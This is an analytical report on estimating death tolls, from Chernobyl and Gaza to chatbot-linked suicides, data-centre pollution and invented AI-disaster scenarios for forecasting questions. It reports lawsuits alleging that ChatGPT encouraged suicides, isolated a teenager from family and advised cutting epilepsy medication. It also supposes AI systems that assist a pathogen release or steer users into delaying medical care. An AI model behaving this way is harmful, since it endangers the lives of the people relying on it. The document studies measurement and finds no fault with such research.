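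The high dose greatly raised children's risk of thyroid cancer, which is otherwise very rare at that age. Suppose a region normally has 5 childhood cases a year and suddenly has 50. Even if the true baseline were 10, there would still be 40 extra cases. A twofold error in the baseline for all cancers would be far larger than the projected toll. Because leukaemia is also fairly rare, researchers have been able to see some increase in it among the most exposed workers.

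Experts at first doubted the reports of thyroid cancer, and Fairlie and Sumner treat this as a warning against ruling out other effects too early. But thyroid cancer adds very little to the death toll, since almost 99% of patients survive and the release counts only nine deaths among children. The release gives a figure of about 4,000 for the thyroid cancers found in the records, roughly the same as its figure for the deaths that researchers could not detect there.

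### How Yablokov reached 985,000

Unlike projections from radiation dose, a comparison of total death rates could capture deaths from heart disease, stress or heavy drinking as well as cancer. The projections leave out any deaths caused by relocating about 350,000 people, the kind of deaths that Japanese panels certified after the Fukushima evacuation.

Yablokov started from a study of six Russian provinces with considerable fallout and six neighbouring ones with less. After adjusting for age, it found 60,400 extra deaths (54,880 to 65,920) in the contaminated provinces between 1990 and 2004. He then built up the total as follows:

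- 212,000 deaths among 5.65 million people in the contaminated territories of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, from the Russian rate
- 25,500 among 750,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and others who had moved away, at 34 deaths per 1,000
- 170,000 among 10 million people in more contaminated parts of the rest of Europe, at half that rate
- 255,000 among 150 million other Europeans, at 1.7 per 1,000
- 323,000 among 190 million people outside Europe, also at 1.7 per 1,000

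About three-quarters of the total therefore comes from places whose death rates the study did not compare, and from rates that Yablokov assumed. The rate of 34 per 1,000 is also doubtful, because it is right only if all 60,400 extra deaths occurred among the 1.8 million Russians living in highly contaminated territory. Spread over the 7.4 million people in the six provinces, those deaths come to about 8 per 1,000.

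The baseline is a more fundamental problem. Yablokov notes that life expectancy in the region began falling as early as 1987, and it fell further after the Soviet Union broke up. In two Belarusian provinces with little fallout, mortality rose by 37% and 43% between 1985 and 2001, so the two diverged by about 4%. The Russian study's 60,400 deaths are only about 3% to 4% of all deaths in the six provinces over 15 years. If the post-Soviet crisis hit those provinces slightly harder than their neighbours, it could explain the whole excess without any effect from radiation.

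Yablokov's better evidence is that mortality in heavily contaminated Gomel rose by 60%, more than in either of the other two Belarusian provinces. The figures are adjusted for age but perhaps not for smoking, poverty or the departure of healthier people. The pattern is weaker in Russia. Bryansk had the highest thyroid doses of any Russian region, but its age-adjusted death rate in 2002 was the second-lowest of the six contaminated provinces.

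Yablokov suspects that the comparison provinces received more fallout than officials admit, which would make his toll too low. That is possible, but it lets him treat high mortality in either group of provinces as a sign of radiation. Cardis and colleagues, by contrast, think radiation is an unlikely explanation for the rise in adult cancer mortality in Belarus and Ukraine, because mortality from other causes rose too. This would not persuade Yablokov, who argues that cancer is not the most common way radiation kills. But his rate of 34 deaths per 1,000 over 15 years is more than 20 times the lifetime rate in the 9,000 projection, and a collapsing health system and rising poverty seem much likelier than radiation to explain most of the difference.

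### Whether to project at all

UNSCEAR decided not to project deaths among people exposed to low doses because of "unacceptable uncertainties in the predictions", UNIS Vienna reports. It also advises against multiplying very low doses by large populations when the added dose is no higher than natural background radiation, according to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*. The ICRP assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose, but regards this as cautious, meaning that the real risk is probably lower. A cautious assumption is sensible for setting safety limits but tends to overstate a death toll.

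As a rough check on the worldwide dose from Chernobyl, Fairlie and Sumner estimated that 4 billion people outside Europe would receive about 0.025 mSv each by 2056, as much as natural sources deliver in nine days. If the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, that dose raises each person's risk by about one in 800,000, which amounts to 5,000 deaths among 4 billion people. If such small doses are harmless, the true number is zero, and no study could detect the difference.

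The argument for projecting deaths is that a risk can be real even if nobody can measure it. Fairlie and Sumner accept that few of the deaths they predict would be detectable, but note that a study can miss a real effect because it has too few people. They also object to comparisons with natural radiation, since on the same assumptions each year of exposure to it in Britain causes 6,000 to 7,000 future cancer deaths. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, gives 27,000 deaths worldwide as a reasonable estimate, but suggests citing only the order of magnitude, tens of thousands.

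Refusing to give any number can also mislead, since readers may take the 50 recorded deaths for the whole toll. Publishing separate projections for each level of dose would be more informative. The 4,000 figure covers people who received 66 mSv on average, a dose at which the bomb survivors provide some direct evidence. The next 5,000 projected deaths are among 6.8 million people who received about 7 mSv each, less than a decade of natural radiation. Nearly two-thirds of the collective dose behind the projection of 30,000 to 60,000 deaths went to people outside Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, whose average dose was below 1 mSv. Somebody who doubts that risk stays proportional to dose below 10 mSv can still accept a toll of roughly 4,000, but would have to reject most of the 30,000.

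## AI deaths already being counted: chatbot-linked suicides and data-centre pollution

People already attribute two kinds of death toll to AI. Journalists and campaigners list individuals who died, mostly by suicide, after long conversations with a chatbot. Researchers estimate how many people die each year from the air pollution that data centres cause, but they cannot identify them. Chernobyl also has both kinds of toll, with about 50 recorded radiation deaths and a projected 4,000.

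### Who keeps the chatbot lists

As of 7 March 2026, the website LLMDeathCount listed 23 deaths of people aged 13 to 83, according to an article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's website. Sixteen involved ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and two involved Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The true total has probably risen since, because IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit over a 15-year-old boy who died that April.

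In late 2025, Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade* counted nine deaths tied to ChatGPT, including five suicides that led to lawsuits. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes a rival chatbot, repeated the figure of nine on X. Forbes traced the claim to an influencer's account and could not verify it, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Linked to Nine Deaths Including Five Suicides* (2026). The figure matches Harrison Dupré's count, so it probably came from press reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and that some may be in very fragile mental states.

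In Manifund's *deathbench.com*, a campaigner raising money for a public index of AI deaths says they know of no well-maintained index that publishes its methods. Without published methods, it is hard to tell what a total means. Harrison Dupré's count of nine includes a man who died in a confrontation with police after a breakdown centred on ChatGPT. Her article also describes a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* covers a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and mentions another by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce her epilepsy medication. The shooting victims and the epilepsy patient would belong on a list of all deaths in which a chatbot may have played a part, but not on a list of suicides.

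### What a name on the list proves

Many of the names in counts of chatbot-linked suicides come from lawsuits. Seven families and users sued OpenAI together in November 2025, and four of those cases were over suicides, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. Lawsuits contain allegations, which courts may never rule on. Character.AI settled several families' cases in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided what caused those deaths.

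The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports OpenAI's answer that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and that he had broken its terms of use. Only the first point matters for a death toll, because breaking the terms of use affects who is to blame, not whether he would have lived without the chatbot. If he would have died anyway, the case resembles that of the Düsseldorf patient, whom prosecutors decided no hospital could have saved.

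In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon reviewed 71 news articles covering 36 separate cases of psychiatric harm. Among the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents. The abstract reports 35 suicide deaths out of 61 "cases", but the review covers only 36 cases, so these must be counts of articles. A death that several newspapers covered would be counted several times, so 35 is probably too high as a death toll.

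A chat log in which a chatbot discourages a teenager from confiding in his family is much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to his death than the fact that he used it. But even a complete log can't show whether he would have died that month without those messages.

The lists also miss cases. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents found the conversations five months after she died. If they hadn't looked, no record would have linked her death to a chatbot. Lists of chatbot deaths depend on a relative searching a phone, much as Japan's disaster toll depends on a relative filing an application.

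### Why 1.2 million users a week is not a death toll

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI calls its numbers rough estimates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

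The 1.2 million figure measures how many people bring up suicide, and most of them survive. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Even if all 1,400 had shown signs of suicidal intent in their chats that week, more than 99.8% of the 1.2 million would have survived the week.

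Many of these people presumably had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have made some of them safer. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one user in 1,000, that would account for 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

The estimate of 72,000 ordinary suicides a year among users also makes the named cases harder to interpret. It is approximate, because users differ from the world's population in age and country. But with so many expected deaths, some people will by coincidence have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. The 23 named people could be a small fraction of those whose deaths chatbots caused, or they could include some whom the chatbot did not affect.

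### Looking for a 1% rise in US suicides

National statistics probably can't solve this problem, because suicide totals vary too much from year to year. US death certificates recorded about 47,500 suicides in 2019, 46,000 in 2020, 48,200 in 2021, 49,500 in 2022 and 49,300 in 2023. If chatbots raised the 2023 total by 1%, they would cause about 490 deaths that year, fewer than three of the four annual changes in this period. Yet 490 is more than 20 times the number on the tracker, which covers about three years and several countries.

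Nobody could detect this rise in the national total. The number of suicides changed by between 200 and 2,200 from year to year over that period, and by 1,300 on average. Random variation in a count of 49,300 is only about 220 either way, so 490 extra deaths would be barely detectable if analysts knew exactly how many to expect. They don't know the baseline that precisely, as with cancers after Chernobyl. An increase would need to be about 2,600 deaths, or 5%, to clearly exceed the usual changes. The slight fall in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, is not evidence of safety, because a rise of 490 could easily be hidden in it.

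Looking only at young people would help if they were most at risk. About 7,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 die by suicide each year, so 490 extra deaths among them would be a 7% rise. Researchers might notice that, but they would still have to separate the effect of chatbots from other changes in young people's lives.

Linking people's chat use to death records would remove most of the noise. Suppose researchers followed 10 million heavy users and 10 million light users of similar age, sex and location. At the average US rate, about 1,500 people in each group would die by suicide in a year. If heavy use raised the risk by 20%, about 1,800 heavy users would die instead. That difference of 300 is about five times the difference of 57 or so that chance would normally produce. In the national total, an increase of 300 would be too small to detect.

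A harder problem is that lonely or depressed people may talk to chatbots more, so heavy users might die at a higher rate even if the chatbot did nothing. Releasing a product update to users at random could avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update that, by the company's own measure, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. If OpenAI had first given the update to a randomly chosen half of its users, researchers could have compared deaths in the two halves and attributed any difference beyond chance to the update. They would have needed OpenAI's account records as well as government death records, because death certificates do not record chatbot use.

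Existing research is far from being able to count the suicides chatbots cause. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who work for the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found that studies of how chatbots respond to suicide risk rely almost entirely on single messages written by researchers. They concluded that the real-world effect on young people's suicide risk "remains unknown" and called for studies that follow young users over time.

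According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, two preprints on chatbot-related delusions analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, some of whom had submitted their logs to an organisation for people who had suffered AI-related psychosis. Researchers can use such a sample to study how a conversation goes wrong, but not to estimate how often this happens.

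### Deaths that chatbots may prevent

When someone decides not to die after talking to a chatbot, there is no lawsuit or newspaper report. The lists therefore count deaths without subtracting lives saved, which have to be estimated from other evidence.

The evidence that chatbots prevent suicides is indirect. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* covers both general chatbots and products designed for people in crisis. Its main outcomes include reductions in suicidal thoughts, how well chatbots assess risk and how much people use them. Researchers can't convert a reduction in suicidal thoughts into a number of lives saved without knowing how often such thoughts would have led to death. OpenAI's figure of 65% to 80% has the same limitation, because it measures the chatbot's replies.

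Another kind of AI system offers a better test. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* compared suicides and attempts on the Stockholm metro's tracks before and after AI-based cameras came into use in late 2021. Using control series, it found a reduction. The main analysis covers only the first year of use. The paper treats later data as exploratory because extensive media coverage of the cameras began in late 2022 and could have affected the numbers.

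This design works because the cameras had a known starting date and could affect deaths only in particular places. But hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots gradually, and a chatbot can influence a death anywhere.

### From electricity to deaths

Han, Wu, Shaolei Ren and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Health-Informed Computing* that pollution from American data centres killed 433 people in 2023. The paper, revised in 2026, was originally called *The Unpaid Toll*, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) cites it under that title.

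US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of national consumption. Power stations that burn coal and gas emit fine particles (PM2.5), along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which form more particles in the air. For each of 14 grid regions, the researchers calculated data centres' share of electricity consumption and assigned them the same share of power-station emissions. They then added pollution from data centres' backup diesel generators.

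To estimate where the pollution goes, the researchers then used COBRA, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) model that converts emissions at each source into changes in air quality in every county. Particles can travel hundreds of miles. Some of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, partly because its coal plants supply electricity to data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Finally, an exposure–response model converts the added pollution into deaths:

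deaths = expected deaths × (1 − e^(−β × added PM2.5))

PM2.5 is measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air, and β (beta) sets how steeply the risk of death rises with it. COBRA uses two values of β, 0.01133 and 0.00639, which correspond to 12% and 6.6% more deaths for every 10 micrograms per cubic metre. If data centres add 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre to the air of a county with 1 million people and 9,000 deaths a year, the higher value gives about 10 extra deaths a year and the lower about 6. COBRA's central estimate is the midpoint, 8.

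| Year and scenario | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Deaths from generators | Deaths from power stations | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 32 | 401 | 433 (320–546) |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 54 | 650 | 705 (529–880) |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 97 | 1,165 | 1,262 (947–1,576) |

### What the 433 deaths depend on

The ranges in the table show the results from the two curves. They are not uncertainty intervals, because they leave out uncertainty about emissions, how the pollution spreads and how much electricity data centres will use. Uncertainty about electricity use matters most for 2028. The model gives about 2.2 deaths per terawatt-hour in both scenarios, so the difference between 705 and 1,262 deaths is almost entirely due to electricity demand.

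Another weakness is how Han and colleagues divide up power-station emissions. Giving data centres 4% of a region's pollution because they use 4% of its electricity is reasonable accounting, but it doesn't show how much pollution there would be without them. If their demand keeps open an old coal plant that would otherwise have closed, they are responsible for all of its pollution. Han and colleagues note that data-centre demand is already delaying some coal-plant closures, which would make their toll too low in those regions. The toll would be too high in a region that would meet the extra demand mainly from cleaner plants.

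The emissions data are also old. COBRA's projections for 2023 and 2028 reflect regulations as of May 2018, and Han and colleagues warn that later changes may introduce substantial uncertainty. They describe their results as a first approximation from a screening model and say nobody should use them to assign responsibility for an individual's illness or to judge a particular site. A more detailed model of the local air would be needed to settle a dispute like the one in Virginia, where the state's environmental regulator published a response in April 2026 to health claims about a single data centre.

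The curve for fine particles, like the straight line for radiation, has no safe threshold. But the evidence for the particle curve is better at the relevant doses, because studies have found harm at concentrations below the national air-quality standard.

Nobody could confirm the estimated 433 deaths from data-centre pollution using death records, because chance alone can move the annual number of US deaths by about 1,700 either way, four times that figure. The EPA's model allows for differences in where people live, but nobody can compare the estimate with deaths in an America without data centres.

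Deaths from generator pollution could rise quickly in a disaster. Han and colleagues assume that generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, since most run only for tests. On that assumption, they estimate 13 to 19 deaths a year in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres. In a long power cut, a data centre could reach its annual limit within days. Because estimated deaths rise in proportion to emissions, generators emitting their full annual limit across Virginia would cause about 130 to 190 deaths. If an AI system caused the power cut, its toll would include these deaths.

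The 433 deaths come from all computing in American data centres, including video streaming, online shopping and office software, and the paper doesn't estimate AI's share. If AI had used a fifth of the electricity in 2023, the same method would attribute about 87 deaths to it. The projected increase by 2028 is between 272 and 829 deaths a year, and only part of that would be due to AI.

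## Which method could settle which AI question

The highest published death toll was 1.1 times the lowest for one German heatwave and about 20,000 times the lowest for Chernobyl. The table uses central estimates and leaves out their uncertainty intervals.

| Case | Lowest toll | Highest toll | Ratio | Time until a stable figure | Main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, Germany, 22–28 June 2026 | 5,120 | 5,753 | 1.1 | About two weeks | Baseline perhaps slightly low |
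| Heat, British Columbia, 2021 | 619 | 740 | 1.2 | About a year | Coroners missed some deaths |
| Ransomware, US hospitals, 2016–21 | 42 | 77 | 1.8 | Not reached | Choice of comparison hospitals |
| COVID-19, Germany, WHO estimates | 101,505 | 195,000 | 1.9 | More than a year | Trend of the baseline |
| Heat, England, summer 2025 | 1,504 | 3,039 | 2.0 | The following year | Model overestimated the response to heat |
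| Noto earthquake, 2024 | 228 | 748 | 3.3 | Still rising in July 2026 | Panels certify deaths slowly |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | 246 | 814 | 3.3 | Not reached | Certificates missed the effect of cold |
| COVID-19, world, 2020–21 | 5.42 million | 18.2 million | 3.4 | Not reached | Little testing, missing registries |
| COVID-19, India, 2020–21 | 480,000 | 4.74 million | 10 | Not reached | Few certified causes, uncertain registration |
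| Blackout, Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 24 | Not reached | Toll small beside ordinary variation |
| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | 64 | 4,645 | 73 | 11 months for the official toll | Certificates omitted the storm; small survey; emigration |
| Chernobyl | Under 50 | 985,000 | About 20,000 | Not reached | Long delay, tiny doses, assumed rates |

Several ratios are large because the lowest figure is a list of named cases. Excluding the list of 64 deaths and the household survey, the estimates for Maria differ by a factor of about three.

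Four conditions helped the methods agree on the German heatwave. Researchers knew the exposure in every place on every day, and the registry recorded practically every death. Heat kills within days, so one week of data included most of the deaths. Deaths in a normal June week also vary little, so the baseline was probably wrong by only 2% or 3%. Most of the other events lacked at least one of these conditions. Puerto Rico had a good registry but its population was shrinking, India's registration was incomplete, and Chernobyl's cancers took decades to appear.

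The four conditions don't guarantee agreement. England had all of them in 2025, but its model still predicted twice as many deaths as officials observed. Spain largely had them during the blackout, but an excess of 167 deaths is under 5% of what the country expects in three days. So the toll also has to be large compared with the baseline.

Deaths that come long after a disaster can go uncounted even where registration is excellent. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* tracked 501 storms and found extra deaths for 15 years after each one. It put the average toll at 7,000 to 11,000 deaths per storm, while government statistics give an average of 24 immediate deaths. The estimate is less certain than a toll for one week, because so much else changes in 15 years. Spread over that period, it comes to only about 470 to 730 deaths a year, which would be very hard to detect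 after any single storm. If an AI disaster had effects lasting this long, nobody could count those deaths from that one event, so a forecasting question has to choose an end date and leave out later deaths.

### Invented scenario 1: a two-week power cut

Suppose an AI-run attack cuts the power for two weeks in a region of 20 million people. At an annual rate of about 9 deaths per 1,000 people, there would normally be 180,000 deaths a year, or about 6,900 in two weeks. Chance alone would typically move the two-week number by about 83, the square root of 6,900, and flu and weather would move it further. If two-week totals normally vary by 3%, the standard error is about 207 deaths and the 95% margin of error is about 400.

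A toll of 1,000 would raise deaths by 14% and show clearly, but a toll of 100 would raise them by 1.4%, which nobody could distinguish from the normal variation between fortnights.

Showing that a toll passed a threshold is harder than showing that people died. If the true toll equals the threshold of 1,000, the estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it. With a margin of error of 400, the answer is clear only when the estimate is below 600 or above 1,400.

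Comparison with a neighbouring region that kept its power would help, because the same flu and weather would affect both. If that region also had 20 million people and its deaths ran 2% above normal, the analyst could raise the expected number of deaths in the blacked-out region by 2%. At best this would cut the margin to about 230 deaths, because chance variation in two regions of this size prevents a smaller one. That would still be too wide to detect 100 extra deaths.

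If the threshold is 100 deaths, the resolver should start with named cases. If coroners list 100 people who died because of the outage, the answer is almost certainly Yes, because such lists usually miss more deaths than they wrongly include. If they list only 60, the question remains open. Reviewing a random sample of all deaths wouldn't help much. If the outage caused 100 of 7,000 deaths, a sample of 500 would include about 7 of them, but could easily include 3 or 12 by chance. A panel would do better to review every death among the people most at risk, such as dialysis patients and those who relied on oxygen machines at home.

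Ending the count a week or two after the power returns would miss some victims but give a much clearer answer than counting for twelve weeks to include delayed deaths. The region would normally have about 41,400 deaths in twelve weeks. Even if that number typically varies by only 2%, the margin of error grows to about 1,600, enough to hide a toll of 1,000.

### Invented scenario 2: an epidemic that AI made more likely

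Suppose a group releases a pathogen after getting help from an AI system. An inquiry concludes that the help raised the group's chance of success from 2% to 10%. The country has a complete death registry, and the epidemic causes 50,000 excess deaths.

Excess deaths are the right place to start because the count does not depend on who got tested. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* used confirmed and probable COVID-19 deaths as its lower bound and excess deaths as its upper bound. These bounds work when an epidemic prevents few deaths from other causes, but in France the upper bound would have been below the lower bound.

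The resolver must then decide how many of the 50,000 deaths to count. The AI's help accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points in the group's chance of success, so the attributable fraction is 80%, or 40,000 deaths. But if the AI affected only whether the epidemic happened, its help caused either all 50,000 deaths, because the group would have failed without it, or none, because the group would have succeeded anyway. The figure of 40,000 is the average of these two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

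A question with a threshold of 45,000 would therefore resolve Yes if the resolver counts every death and No if the resolver counts only the share attributed to the AI's help. An epidemic either happens or doesn't, so it makes more sense to count all the deaths if the AI's help was more likely than not necessary, and none otherwise. At 80%, all the deaths would count. If the help had raised the chance of success only from 6% to 10%, the fraction would be 40% and no deaths would count. Either way, the answer depends on the inquiry's probabilities, which nobody could check against data because the group made only one attempt.

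Counting a share of the deaths is more reasonable when the AI changed the size of an epidemic that was going to happen anyway. Suppose a faulty AI monitoring system delayed the first warning by two weeks, and modellers estimate 30,000 deaths with a prompt warning and 50,000 with the delay. The fault then caused about 20,000 deaths.

Climate researchers make the same kind of comparison for heatwaves. One study listed by Carbon Brief attributed 27% of the deaths in a 2018 heatwave in Zurich to climate change, and another attributed 11% to 15% of those in British Columbia in 2021. Applied to the 619 deaths that coroners counted in British Columbia, that share is 68 to 93 deaths. The heatwave's total toll is therefore above a threshold of 100 deaths, but the part attributed to climate change is below it. A question about AI has to specify whether to count deaths in a disaster that AI caused or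 deaths that would not have happened without AI.

### Invented scenario 3: a small risk for millions of users

Suppose 30 million people use an AI system for medical advice, and it raises the users' annual death rate by 0.5% by persuading some of them to wait too long before seeing a doctor. If they would otherwise die at the same rate as the region above, about 270,000 of them would die in a year without the system, so it causes about 1,350 deaths. A 1% error in that baseline is 2,700 deaths, so total mortality can't show the effect, just as it can't show a small rise in suicides.

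The company could give a corrected version to a random half of its users, as OpenAI could have done with its ChatGPT update. It would expect 135,000 deaths in that half and 135,675 in the other, a difference of 675, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 520. So even an experiment that included every user would miss the harm about three times in four.

Counting deaths from one relevant cause works much better. Suppose all the extra deaths are from heart attacks, which normally account for 5% of deaths. Each half would normally have 6,750 heart-attack deaths, and the half with the faulty version would have 675 more. That 10% rise is more than five times the difference chance would typically produce. Childhood thyroid cancer stood out after Chernobyl for the same reason. But the researchers would have to choose the cause before looking at the results. If they tested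 50 causes of death, two or three would probably show a "significant" difference even if the advice were harmless.

A resolver can't run this experiment, and the company may not want to. If a question resolves No when no study exists, forecasters may do well by predicting that nobody will look. The question could instead ask whether a study of a specified design will report at least 1,000 deaths by a certain date. It could also exclude diffuse harm more firmly than Manifold's 1,000-death market does. If neither suits, the site could cancel the question when no study exists.

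### Invented scenario 4: the death registry is gone

Suppose an AI-run attack starts fires and explosions across a country of 10 million people and destroys its death registry. Hospitals list 6,000 dead and burial societies list 5,000, with 2,000 names on both lists. Together the lists contain 9,000 different people, but some victims are probably on neither.

Capture–recapture estimates the total from the overlap between incomplete lists. Biologists first used it to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turned up in the next catch. With two lists, the formula is

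total deaths = (names on the first list × names on the second list) / names on both

The hospitals recorded 2,000 of the burial societies' 5,000 names, or 40%. If the hospitals' 6,000 names were also 40% of all deaths, the total was 6,000 × 5,000 / 2,000 = 15,000, of which 6,000 are on neither list.

The result depends on matching the names correctly. If clerks miss 400 of the 2,000 shared names because the spellings differ, the overlap falls to 1,600 and the estimate rises to 18,750.

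The formula also assumes that people on one list are as likely as anyone else who died to be on the other. Suppose 8,000 people died in towns, where each list recorded 60% of the deaths, and 7,000 died in the countryside, where each recorded 10%. Each list would have 5,500 names, with 2,950 on both, and the formula would give about 10,250 deaths instead of 15,000. Analysts can correct this by applying the formula to towns and countryside separately, if they know where each person died. A third list also helps, because they can use it to estimate how strongly the lists depend on one another.

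Adding more lists of deaths doesn't help in places that none of them covers. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which used three lists for part of its study period, notes that all three may have had too little coverage to find deaths in smaller towns. Two of the lists also drew on social media, so they may not have been independent.

Capture–recapture can estimate only the kinds of deaths that appear on the lists. If the lists contain victims of fires and explosions, the method will estimate how many more people died that way. It will not count heart patients who died because pharmacies had closed. To estimate those deaths, researchers need a household survey that asks about every death, and a baseline death rate to subtract.

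### The two methods in Gaza

Researchers have used both methods to estimate deaths in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Gaza's Hamas-controlled health ministry reported 37,877 violent deaths by 30 June 2024. *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a capture–recapture study by Jamaluddine and colleagues that estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury by that date, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525. By that estimate, the ministry missed about 41% of the deaths.

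The study used three lists, but the ministry produced two of them and the third came from obituaries on social media. Spagat and colleagues note that plausible models of the same three lists gave intervals extending from 47,457 to 88,332.

The most detailed criticism of the study is an opinion article by Brown (2025), *Searching for High-Quality, Unbiased, Honest Statistical Research*. One of the ministry's lists, from a survey of the population, had 7,581 names, the obituaries had 3,190, and 548 people were on both. The simple formula gives 44,130 deaths for that pair of lists, and 52,034 and 79,686 for the other two pairs. Brown concludes that the method is unreliable here because all three results fall outside the study's interval.

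That is less damaging than it sounds, because each two-list result assumes that the lists are independent. A three-list model can allow for dependence, so its estimate need not agree with any of the two-list results. Brown also objects that people moved in and out of Gaza, but the method estimates the number of people who had already died, which migration does not change. His point about matching is stronger. He calculates that if 7.5% of the names on that pair of lists were duplicates, the result would fall almost exactly to the ministry's figure. The wide gap between 44,130 and 79,686 also shows that some lists were far from independent, so the final toll depends heavily on how the model handles dependence.

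Spagat and colleagues ran a household survey that did not use the ministry's lists. Between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025, interviewers visited 2,000 households and asked what had happened to everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently and 64 of other causes. After adjusting the sample to match the population's age, sex, household size and place of origin, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths (63,600 to 86,800), compared with the 49,090 the ministry had reported.

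The survey's estimate rests on 393 deaths, compared with 38 in the Puerto Rico survey. If those 393 deaths were independent, chance alone would give a margin of error of about 7,400. The published margin is 11,600 because deaths cluster in families and neighbourhoods and some people in the sample are weighted more heavily than others. The survey also gives 16,300 non-violent deaths, of which about 7,700 would have happened anyway. The excess is 8,540 (4,540 to 12,500), but this interval does not include uncertainty about the baseline of 7,700.

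Some of the survey's known gaps make its death toll too low. Interviewers could not find households in which everyone had died or enter the north of Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, although they interviewed people who had fled those areas. Another 12,200 people were missing, and the main estimate counts all of them as alive.

Critics argue that other errors make the toll too high. AlphaGalileo's *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey* reports a reanalysis of the survey's public data by the demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the independent researcher Mark Zlochin. They found that interviewers had covered only small parts of their assigned areas, and that areas meant to be separate overlapped. Zlochin writes in The Jewish Chronicle that one team did about 8% of the interviews but recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths. He adds that in one place this team found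 deaths in 10 of 20 households, while another team a few buildings away found none.

Spagat and colleagues had noticed this team, and explain that it worked in heavily attacked areas and in shelters that gave priority to bereaved families. Leaving it out reduces their estimate to 64,100. Their explanation doesn't fully answer Zlochin, because the team also reported unusually small households with few children. Adjusting for household size and age can correct the sample's overall make-up, but not a team's tendency to choose bereaved families. Zlochin would exclude a second team too, and says that removing both cuts the estimate by more than a fifth, to somewhat below 60,000. That is still well above the ministry's figure of 49,090, although he notes that the margin of error then reaches down to it.

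A third estimate adds less support than it seems to. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*, put the toll at 78,318 (70,614 to 87,504) by the end of 2024. Their model divides the reported deaths by the share of deaths that the ministry is thought to record:

true deaths = reported deaths / reporting rate

Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues describe the closeness of their result to the survey's as "robust mutual validation", but they took their reporting rate from the capture–recapture study. Dividing the 45,541 deaths reported to the end of 2024 by that rate, 59%, gives about 77,200. The survey therefore supports the capture–recapture rate, but the three estimates come from only two independent sources. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed rate is the largest source of uncertainty in their life expectancy results.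 When they assumed less under-reporting, life expectancy in Gaza came out about ten years higher.

Survey questions can matter as much as the method. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* calculated three tolls to June 2011 from one survey of 1,976 households. Counting every violent death reported in respondents' households gave 200,000. Counting only those with a death certificate gave 140,000, as did separate questions about siblings.

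In the invented country of 10 million, 15,000 deaths would be 0.15% of the population, compared with an estimated 3.4% in Gaza. A survey the size of Gaza's would include about 15 victims, so its estimate could be wrong by half in either direction. Cutting that margin to roughly 16% would take about ten times as many interviews. Lists would suit such a toll better, while a survey suits a catastrophe that kills several per cent of the population. Both methods need access to the affected areas. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* used 496 small surveys, which still appeared to miss densely populated parts of the south and centre of the country.

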